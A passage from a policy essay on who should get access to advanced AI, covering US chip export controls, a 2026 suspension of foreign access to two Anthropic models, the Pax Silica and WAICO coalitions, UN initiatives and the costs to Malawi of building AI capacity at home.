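All 18 close allies were rich. The middle group included most of the world's poor countries, such as Malawi, Nepal, Bangladesh and Kenya. Some of the very poorest, including South Sudan, Haiti and the Central African Republic, were in the strictest group because the United States restricts arms sales to them. It imposed those restrictions in response to wars and abuses, not because of any plan to build AI.

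The caps themselves would hardly have affected a poor country. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by MIRI's figures, 50,000 chips would cost more than $1.5 billion. Malawi would not have bought nearly that many, while India would have reached its limit quickly. The rule would have harmed Malawi less directly, by giving investors a reason to build large regional data centres in countries with no cap. It also described no way for a country to move up a group. Carnegie wanted Washington to say openly that countries could move up, partly to counter the impression that it meant to exclude the Global South for good.

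Allies also complained. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle group. The grouping divided the European Union, so a Polish company faced a cap that a German competitor did not. Carnegie recommended putting the whole Union in the favoured group.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule would have taken effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding it and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Selective access requires a cutoff, and the countries just below this one included governments whose help Washington wanted.

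### Chip exports after the rule

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left chip exports under the older controls. These require licences for arms-embargoed countries and for others, mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia, where Washington fears that chips may be passed on. Buyers in countries outside both groups, such as Kenya and Ghana, no longer faced the prospect of a national cap. In law, at least, many poor countries were better off than they would have been under the rule.

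Washington has handled the largest foreign projects through individual decisions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. In January 2026 it began reviewing case by case applications to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse these applications, because the policy was meant to keep such chips from China, the main rival.

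Carnegie had warned about the drawbacks of deal-making. The Biden administration needed months to help broker one agreement between Microsoft and G42, and the State and Commerce departments have few people to negotiate dozens more. If the staff can't keep up, countries lose access without anyone having decided to refuse them. A Gulf state with cheap energy and billions to invest can get a minister's attention, but a small African state asking for a few hundred chips probably can't. A published quota, if large enough, would have given that small state more predictable access than negotiation does.

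Deals can also fail because the seller overrates its product. Carnegie argues that if Washington asks for too much, the buyer may turn to China. For now, Huawei's small output limits this threat for chips. The threat is more serious for models, because Chinese developers publish capable open-weight ones.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

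Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacked some of them and went to fewer customers. The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

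The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including people working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. That made it hard to block only the people it covered. A company can usually see which country a request comes from, but location does not reveal citizenship. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software, and the developer may know only which business holds the account. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, and kept its other models running.

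The suspension ended on 30 June. The UK government's AI Security Institute says it was testing Mythos 5 in July, so at least one foreign institution had the model by then. Anthropic kept the two products separate when it announced the 5.2 versions in November, offering Fable to the general public and letting organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos.

A supporter of selective access could defend the directive as a quick response to an uncertain danger, because a short suspension does less harm than a wave of break-ins if a safeguard might have failed. But nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. An American criminal could have used the same weakness, and a British hospital was no more likely to use it than an American one. The Commerce Department may have acted against foreigners because export law gave it power over them. The directive also treated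 allies and rivals alike, so for 18 days it worked against the policy it was supposed to serve.

The practical burden fell on customers too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every tool that might send requests to a restricted model, find out which foreign employees used it, and prepare a substitute. A multinational can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a ten-person firm in Nairobi that had built its product on Fable 5 would have struggled even to learn whether the directive covered it.

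### "Trusted partners" and the British testers

The obvious fix is to specify which foreigners may have access. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, has discussed access for "trusted partners". The US government also has an unpublished framework for access to American models.

A government has a respectable reason to keep its criteria secret. If they were published, an adversary could learn which capabilities worry the government most, or a front company could learn how to pass as a trusted customer. But the government could keep those details secret and still publish who decides, what security a recipient must have, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. The Diffusion Rule had many faults, but a minister in Dhaka could work out from it how many chips the country could import. A ministry facing an unpublished framework does not know whether to spend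 its money on better computer security, a diplomatic agreement or neither.

The other six members of the G7 were all in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group. Access limited to them would add nothing for poor countries unless the G7 later extended it to others, as Amodei's coalition is supposed to do. That extension would again need a test that outsiders can see.

Even the closest allies could not rely on being trusted. In late September 2026 the White House asked the largest American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving new models to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The administration said American authorities should check American companies' systems first. The developers did not object, and Anthropic limited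 the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1.

The US government reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. The institute would again get models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. Britain had a specialised institute with a record of testing these models and a minister who could argue its case in Washington, and few other governments have either.

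The September request is hard to justify on security grounds. Britain was not a likely route to China, and testers look for the same weaknesses that had alarmed Washington in June. A second team might find a flaw that the first one missed. The best argument for the request is that as few people as possible should have access to a model before anyone knows what it can do. That justifies a short delay, but not using nationality to decide which experts see the model.

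### What Pax Silica promises

During these disputes, the State Department was building a coalition around the supply chain. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology-policy think-tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

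The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a statement of intentions a few hundred words long. Members want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted networks and data centres, and strengthen checks on investment. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration does not oblige members to refuse chips or models to anyone, including countries that have not signed it. The European Commission, which signed for the European Union on 25 June 2026, confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, a report in the Chinese state-run Global Times that relays Euronews.

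Members get an equally loose commitment in return. They will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the whole range of AI technology, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner or set quantities or dates. If Washington refused a member a licence, that member could not cite anything in the text to contest the decision.

The United States is preparing some practical benefits. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama. The National (2026) reported that the American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, wanted goods shipped by trusted partners to be pre-approved and processed faster. As of mid-November, however, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to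 Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that any of the fund had been spent or that anyone had won the cargo contract.

The planned $250 million fund would buy only about 8,000 H100s at MIRI's price per chip, even if the government spent all of it on hardware. The government plans to spend the money on supply chains instead, so the fund suits countries that have minerals, a port or a factory site. A country with none of these has little to offer the coalition, yet it may need help getting AI the most.

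Hosting a project can be unpopular too. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government that offers land to win a place in the supply chain may place much of the burden on its own citizens.

Pax Silica also has critics within the rich world. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean objects that the initiative binds nobody, lacks focus, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Canada had been in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group, so being treated as a close ally under one American scheme did not guarantee a place in the next. French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", since it could deepen the reliance on American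 suppliers that the European Union says it wants to reduce.

A separate text on widening access to AI and the infrastructure to use it, the AI Opportunity Statement, attracted 35 signatories at the June 2026 summit. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the statement favours policies for growth over strict regulation. The American coalition therefore differs greatly from the treaties that Trager, Scher and their colleagues proposed. Limiting dangerous training runs is not a condition of joining, and Washington might be suspicious of a state with a strict national AI law.

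### The San Francisco Declaration

A smaller group of countries set more specific aims in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signers will work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give an adversary a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms. The signers also proposed five working groups, including one on security and one on the use of AI in major industries.

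Reports differ on the number of signers mainly because some count the United States and others count only its partners. Ten governments signed on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign that week, which would have made 14. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted the United States and nine others.

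| Text | Date | Signers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Wider access to AI and its infrastructure |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 on the day | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

The ten are the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. India is the only one that the World Bank does not class as high-income. It had complained about being placed in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, and less than two years later it was one of the ten. Selective access can therefore widen, at least for a country as large and strategically useful as India.

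The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, were not among the ten. Some European governments feared that the American rules were too broad and could limit their freedom to set technology policy. According to Guancha, the declaration contains no common list of controlled goods and no binding restriction on exports to China. Its members could agree on both later, but for now each decides alone what to sell and to whom.

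### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Pax Silica's members had joined without promising to stay out of other groups. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter that would have told partner countries they could not remain in the American coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Twenty-nine governments had founded that framework, the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, puts the number of intended recipients at 35 countries.

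*Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described the letter as unsent on 17 August. It is unclear whether the State Department has sent it since. A leaked draft can still work as a warning, and it lets Washington see how partners react before committing.

Supporters of selective access can fairly defend such a letter by arguing that a coalition cannot let the sensitive technology it shares reach its main rival, and that a member of both organisations might pass on what it learned. But Pax Silica had promised its members little sensitive technology, and a country can join WAICO without handing over its chips. A condition on specific goods, such as a ban on letting Chinese engineers into a data centre with American hardware, would deal with the risk of leaks more directly than a letter requesting loyalty would have.

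Qi and Yin (2026) gave the Chinese reply in the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, which reported observers' warnings that the demand could split the world's AI supply chains and would fail. Chinese state media have an obvious interest in saying so. A split would still hurt small countries that buy from both sides, and one of them has already had to consider that risk.

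Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British security think-tank RUSI, explains that the country makes none of the core technology it needs and hopes AI will help its economy depend less on oil. Joining both organisations keeps two groups of suppliers available and gives the government a say in any rules they write.

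Kazakhstan depends considerably on the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights published by the American company Meta. The government and the American developer Firebird plan a $10 billion data centre complex with 100,000 chips at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. Even if each of those chips counted as only one H100, the project would have used up the Diffusion Rule's doubled national allowance.

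Kazakhstan had so much to lose that it looked easy to pressure. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* reported that it was being asked to choose between the two organisations, but it left neither. On 2 October, about six weeks after news of the draft letter, the American developer's local company and two Kazakh telecommunications companies signed an initial agreement for a data centre. Kazakhstan still belonged to both organisations on 22 October, when RUSI described it as the only Pax Silica signatory that had also joined WAICO. On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still treated both partnerships as current.

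One explanation is that the letter threatened Kazakhstan's seat in Pax Silica, which matters less to the country than its export licences. Without the seat, it would lose its part in a declaration and perhaps a share of a fund that has yet to pay out. The Commerce Department could refuse the licences whether or not Kazakhstan was a member, and that would stop the Ekibastuz project. But a refusal would also deprive Nvidia and Firebird of a large customer and give Kazakhstan a strong reason to buy whatever Chinese companies could supply.

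## The case for giving every country access

Kazakhstan could deal with both coalitions because each wanted something from it. A country with no minerals, no port and no spare electricity has little to offer either. Many developing-country governments, United Nations officials and campaigners think such a country should still be able to use advanced AI, whether or not it has signed a treaty or joined an alliance. China agrees, and has founded an international organisation on the promise of access for every country.

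### Why outsiders call exclusion unfair

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. It said that the benefits of AI depended on fair access and that developing countries had to take a full part in shaping the rules, according to *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (2025), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The complaint has some basis, since the United States wrote the Diffusion Rule, and MIRI's draft treaty gives the United States and China the first seats on the council that can amend the treaty. Governments that had no part in writing such rules will resent being penalized for refusing to sign them.

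Campaigners add that poor countries already contribute to AI development. In July 2026, two civil-society networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. It describes the South as supplying badly paid labour for training models, along with minerals, land, energy and water, while having no power over the results. Under a strict exclusion treaty, Zambia could keep mining copper for data centres whose owners were barred from serving Zambian customers.

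Most countries have also done little to create the danger. American and Chinese developers produced the great majority of 2025's notable models. The two networks therefore want AI agreements to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the 1992 climate convention. Under that principle, every state shares the duty to protect the climate, but rich states, which have emitted the most, must do more. For AI, it would place most of the burden of control on the states whose developers built the risky systems.

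These complaints call for different remedies. A state without a voice needs a seat and a vote, which it could get without receiving any chips. A state whose workers and mines supply the industry has a claim to better pay, but a country that supplies neither has a weaker claim. A clean record justifies lighter duties but doesn't remove the need for inspection. In climate policy, governments can work out who caused the damage because past emissions stay in the atmosphere. AI treaty drafters, by contrast, mainly fear systems that nobody has built yet, and a country with no AI industry could host such a system within a few years if a foreign company put a large data centre there. Inspectors would therefore still have reason to visit, but it would be hard to justify charging that country for the inspections.

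The unfairness is greatest when members withhold something harmless, because the refusal then protects nobody.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India made a similar charge against the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire one. India never joined, and it tested several weapons in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, objected in the Foreign Affairs article *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the treaty had made the division between nuclear haves and have-nots permanent. The five kept arsenals that they considered essential to their own security, but told India that it could not justify having its own on the same grounds.

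Singh's argument allowed for two fair outcomes, in which either all states disarm or all have an equal right to security. The same choice exists for AI. A worldwide ban on frontier training would treat the United States and Bangladesh alike. MIRI's draft comes close to this on training, though its council seats and chip rules are unequal. The American policy of supplying allies and refusing rivals is closer to what Singh attacked, because the United States keeps building what it denies to others.

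However, the nuclear comparison only partly supports the case for universal access. India had built its own bomb and wanted other states to stop objecting. Most countries that want AI today need someone to sell or give it to them, which is a much larger demand. The nuclear treaty does make a promise of that kind for civilian technology, since Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. But power stations and warheads are separate objects, even if they share some fuel technology, whereas the same AI model can draft letters for a tax office and look for flaws in a bank's software. Withholding AI therefore does more harm than withholding a weapon would, and its supply is also harder to control.

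### The right to benefit from science

A duty to supply has a firmer legal basis in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. Article 15 recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Article 2 requires each party to work towards these rights with the resources it has, including through international assistance and cooperation. In 2020 the UN committee that monitors the covenant said that states should share the benefits of science with developing countries in particular. The committee also supported precaution where a technology could do serious harm.

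China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are parties to the covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the country with most of the world's AI compute has no obligation under Article 15. Parties may fulfil the duty gradually, and Article 4 permits legal limits that promote the general welfare. These provisions do not entitle any country to a quota of chips, but they count against a blanket ban on ordinary services, because a government would have to explain how cutting off a clinic promotes the general welfare.

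The right also belongs to people, while most proposals would grant access to governments. Sudan has ratified the covenant, so a nurse in Khartoum can claim a share in medical progress, but the covenant gives the Sudanese army no such claim to a surveillance system.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. The accompanying plan, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), calls AI an "international public good". Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published model weights nearly fit this definition, but chips do not.

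Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to the call of the Global South (Botswana Daily News, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Within a month, the agreement had 38 signatories. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

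China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua reported that three days later the foreign ministry was still promising to get the organisation working, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

China's official notice of the signing describes WAICO in general terms, as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds wider access to AI technology and services as an objective. The organisation's main functions are to align technical standards, make systems work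 together and support open-source software. Neither account mentions a membership fee, a voting rule, or any chips, models or money that a member could demand. They also don't mention inspections or limits on dangerous training.

WAICO's members give up little by joining and would lose little by leaving, so it gives nobody a reason to restrain AI development. Its founders might say they never meant it to. But a government that wanted both universal access and limits on dangerous systems would need a second agreement for the limits, and could not use access to persuade countries to sign it.

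WAICO has delivered very little so far. State media say China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, but The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* describes the figure as unconfirmed. Spread across the Group of 77, that would be fewer than 40 places per country. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's planning agency also released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation at the July conference. The briefing, for the American think-tank Brookings, summarises a private discussion among policy experts on 23 July. Some of the experts thought WAICO was for show and lacked clear commitments.

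They also seem to have been wrong that few African states had joined. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counted ten African states among the first 29, and Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed about two weeks later. African governments may want a seat even though the organisation has yet to offer them much, because joining requires little of them and Western groups have rarely offered them one.

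### WAICO compared with fourteen other bodies

To examine how WAICO differs from those clubs, researchers in a study led from Tsinghua University in Beijing scored 15 international AI bodies, agreements and declarations using their public documents (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*). The draft dates from June 2026, before the signing, so they scored WAICO on its stated plans.

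They rated how widely each body opened its membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for any state. They also gave each document 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles and combined five of those scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result ranges from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. A separate machinery score is the number of these five things each one had: a published founding document, permanent staff, funding, a voting procedure, and membership rules.

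| Body or text | Breadth of membership | Orientation | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| BRICS statement on AI | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
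| European Union's AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that no established body combined three features: membership open to every state, no test of political values, and an agenda centred on development. Only China's 2023 declaration had all three, and it was not an organisation. They also scored how strongly each text aimed to close the gap between rich and poor countries. None of the eight Western-led bodies got the top score, while six of the other seven did. This fits the complaint that the best-organised institutions have not made access their main aim.

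The finding that WAICO stands alone is more fragile. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, also admits any state, and its recommendation got the top mark for development. Another half point on one principle would have given the recommendation the same orientation as China's 2023 initiative. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they did not formally test whether separate coders would agree. They chose the two main scales from theory and covered 15 of more than a hundred cases. They also compared the negotiated texts of older bodies with WAICO's early promises, which may be broad because nobody has yet had to pay for them.

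They also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies. The early membership broadly fits this prediction, and experts at the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country had signed. But the camps overlap, since Georgia signed the Council of Europe's human-rights convention on AI in 2024 and WAICO's agreement in 2026.

### What the United Nations has offered

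The UN has more members than either coalition but much less to distribute. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, one sponsored by the United States and one by China, that urged states to help developing countries gain AI skills and access. Neither required anyone to pay for it. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. The largest American technology companies will spend that much on compute in about two days this year. If the fund raised the full amount and spent it all on hardware, it could buy about 96,000 H100s at MIRI's price, or 0.6% of the world's AI compute. The fund would rely on voluntary contributions, so poor countries could not count on it for long-term plans such as building a hospital system.

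The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states and to companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and one of its four themes was the AI divide. Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, which suggests access that a supplier could not withdraw at will.

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. This matters for drafting a safety treaty because most governments run developing countries, and they are unlikely to give up AI supplies or pay for inspectors in return for safety alone.

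The Dialogue let these governments state their views, but it cannot bind states or spend money. Tanner and colleagues record no pledge of hardware or funds from the session. Several of the experts they heard considered it the Global South's first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent an adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue's current mandate ends with its meeting in New York in May 2027.

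In July, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a separate commission of about 44 members, including heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Even with a right to use a hosted model, they couldn't use one until they had electricity and an internet connection.

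### Chips, weights or hosted use

Few advocates specify what every country should have access to, although the risks differ greatly between proposals. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance want investment in "global public compute", which would mean shared data centres. WAICO's functions suggest a focus on open software and published models. UN officials speak of access and skills.

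Universal hosted access is the easiest form of access to reconcile with safety. A company can serve customers in every country and still refuse any customer who tries to hack a bank. Such a policy would judge people by their conduct, whereas the main fault of the American order in June was that it judged them by their nationality. Some criminals would get around the policy with false identities, but they can do that under a national ban too.

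Hosted access also has to be affordable. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, more than a third of the average income in Malawi. Even if suppliers agreed not to block poor countries, many people there could not afford access.

Publishing the weights of the strongest models would be much riskier, because nobody could monitor their use and a skilled user can train away the safeguards. Schools in poor countries could easily get copies, but so could criminals in rich countries. Supporters of openness reply that more people can then look for flaws and that each country can keep its own copy. These are sound arguments for publishing models of ordinary ability. When a model can find serious software flaws, however, there is still a case for delaying publication by some months, because repairs made in that time protect users in every country that installs them.

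That delay harms poor countries in a way its defenders tend to overlook. American and European experts will check the major operating systems, but they have little reason to check a payment system written in Dhaka. A fair version of the policy would also give early access to vetted security teams in Bangladesh, perhaps through a monitored service. Such teams could qualify on their security and competence, even if their governments had not signed the treaty.

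Weights can also be of little use to a country that lacks the chips to run them. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a country would need at least 18 of them, costing about $560,000, just to load the model. That is slightly more hardware than MIRI's draft lets anyone run outside a monitored facility. Smaller open models need far less hardware but are less capable.

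Supplying chips to every country would be the most expensive promise, and large clusters would bring back the security problem. Shared data centres open to inspectors could be a compromise, and would not require any government to prove its loyalty to a supplier. They would still need funding, which the governments most vocal in support of universal access have not offered.

### China's own conduct

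Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance. Chinese companies have partly acted on this by releasing models that people in other countries can download. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to The Next Web, against 418 million in 2026 for Google's open Gemma models. These counts overstate the number of users because they include automated and repeated downloads, but the lead is large. The experts at the Brookings discussion suggested that China had done more to improve other countries' abilities by releasing models than by making diplomatic commitments.

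China's companies also have selfish reasons to publish their models' weights. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, argues that China lacks the compute to serve the world from its own data centres, so publishing weights moves the running costs to the users. Foreign developers who adapt the models also improve them for free and get used to Chinese standards. A model is just as useful to a school in Laos whatever the motive for publishing it, but a company that publishes for commercial reasons could stop if its interests change. Participants in the Brookings discussion already saw Chinese developers moving towards staged releases and a mixture of open and closed models.

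China has also withheld supplies. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and magnets made with them. The rule applied to buyers everywhere, and carmakers in India and Europe ran short of magnets. China defended the licences as a matter of national security, as the United States does its controls on chip exports. The principle that no country should monopolise a technology would be more convincing if China also applied it to the materials whose supply it dominates.

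WAICO also restricts membership, admitting only sovereign states. Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as one, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has no obvious way to join. WAICO does not require its members to respect human rights. That puts China at odds with the campaigners, who want development based on rights and object to the power of Chinese corporations as well as American ones.

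Hardware is the part of its promise that China is least able to keep. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese developers are short of chips, so Beijing has few to spare for the 37 other signatories. Kazakhstan, one of the richest of them, still runs its national supercomputers on American chips.

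## The case for building at home and using open models

Treaty members, friendly governments and donors can all stop supplying a country with AI. Supporters of self-reliance, which governments usually call AI sovereignty, therefore argue that a country should have its own chips, models and skills, so that its hospitals and tax offices never need permission from abroad to use AI.

The American order of June 2026 strengthened the case for building at home and using open models. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that many allies were hedging against American technology because they found Washington's export decisions unpredictable and increasingly saw them as weapons. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order and told the court that losing the models was making its business less viable.

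Few governments want complete independence. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reported that the European Union stressed digital sovereignty after the June order, while Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". He was promoting American exports, but his objection has some merit. A country that builds a poor copy of something it could buy cheaply is worse off as long as it can keep buying, which the June order made less certain.

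### What each option would cost Malawi

Malawi is a useful test case because it is one of the world's poorest countries. Its government planned to spend about 8.05 trillion kwacha in the 2025–26 financial year, or $4.6 billion at the official exchange rate, and expected to borrow almost a third of that.

Training a frontier model is the most ambitious form of self-reliance. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 computing operations to train, though it labels the figure speculative. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve about 40% of that. The run would therefore need

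5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

or about 350 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $700 million, before salaries and failed experiments.

If nobody would rent chips to a country, it would have to own them. xAI used a cluster of about 200,000 chips, which would cost $6.2 billion at MIRI's price per chip. That is more than Malawi's government spends in a year. The chips would also draw nearly 300 megawatts, about half the capacity of all Malawi's power stations.

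A good model some way behind the frontier takes far less computing to train. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, that is about $8 million of rented computing. Moonshot also had experienced researchers, a huge collection of text and the results of earlier experiments, all of which Malawi would find much harder to get than $8 million. Malawi would also gain little from training such a model itself, since Moonshot published the weights.

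Adapting such a model is much cheaper. Developers take published weights and train them a little further on local material, such as court judgments or textbooks in a local language. A Chilean research centre and partners across Latin America released Latam-GPT this way in February 2026, at a cost of about $550,000. The result reflects the region better than the original model did, but the project relied on American companies for both the weights, which came from Meta's Llama, and the chips, which it used through Amazon's cloud. For a model in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, a lack of digital text may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

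In 2025 Cassava Technologies, an African telecommunications and data-centre company, planned to invest up to $720 million in 12,000 Nvidia chips in five countries, or about $60,000 per chip. At that rate, a national data centre with 1,000 chips would cost Malawi about $60 million, and the government would have to replace the chips after about five years.

Countries can also pool their money. Malawi belongs to the Southern African Development Community, which has 16 members. If the members built a 12,000-chip network at Cassava's price and split the bill equally, each would pay $45 million. If they paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Malawi's share would be closer to $10 million.

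| Option | Estimated cost to Malawi | Share of one year's government spending |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the chips for a frontier training run | $6.2 billion | 135% |
| Rent the chips for the same run | $700 million | 15% |
| Own a data centre with 1,000 chips | $60 million | 1.3% |
| Pay an equal share of a regional network | $45 million | 1% |
| Adapt an open-weight model | $550,000 | 0.01% |

Pooling chips lets each member use a larger cluster when it needs one and spreads the cost of scarce engineers, though it doesn't make the chips cheaper. It also makes members dependent on the government that hosts the machines, which can cut them off. For example, if South Africa hosted the network and joined a treaty that banned rentals to outsiders, it would have to disconnect any partner that had stayed out.

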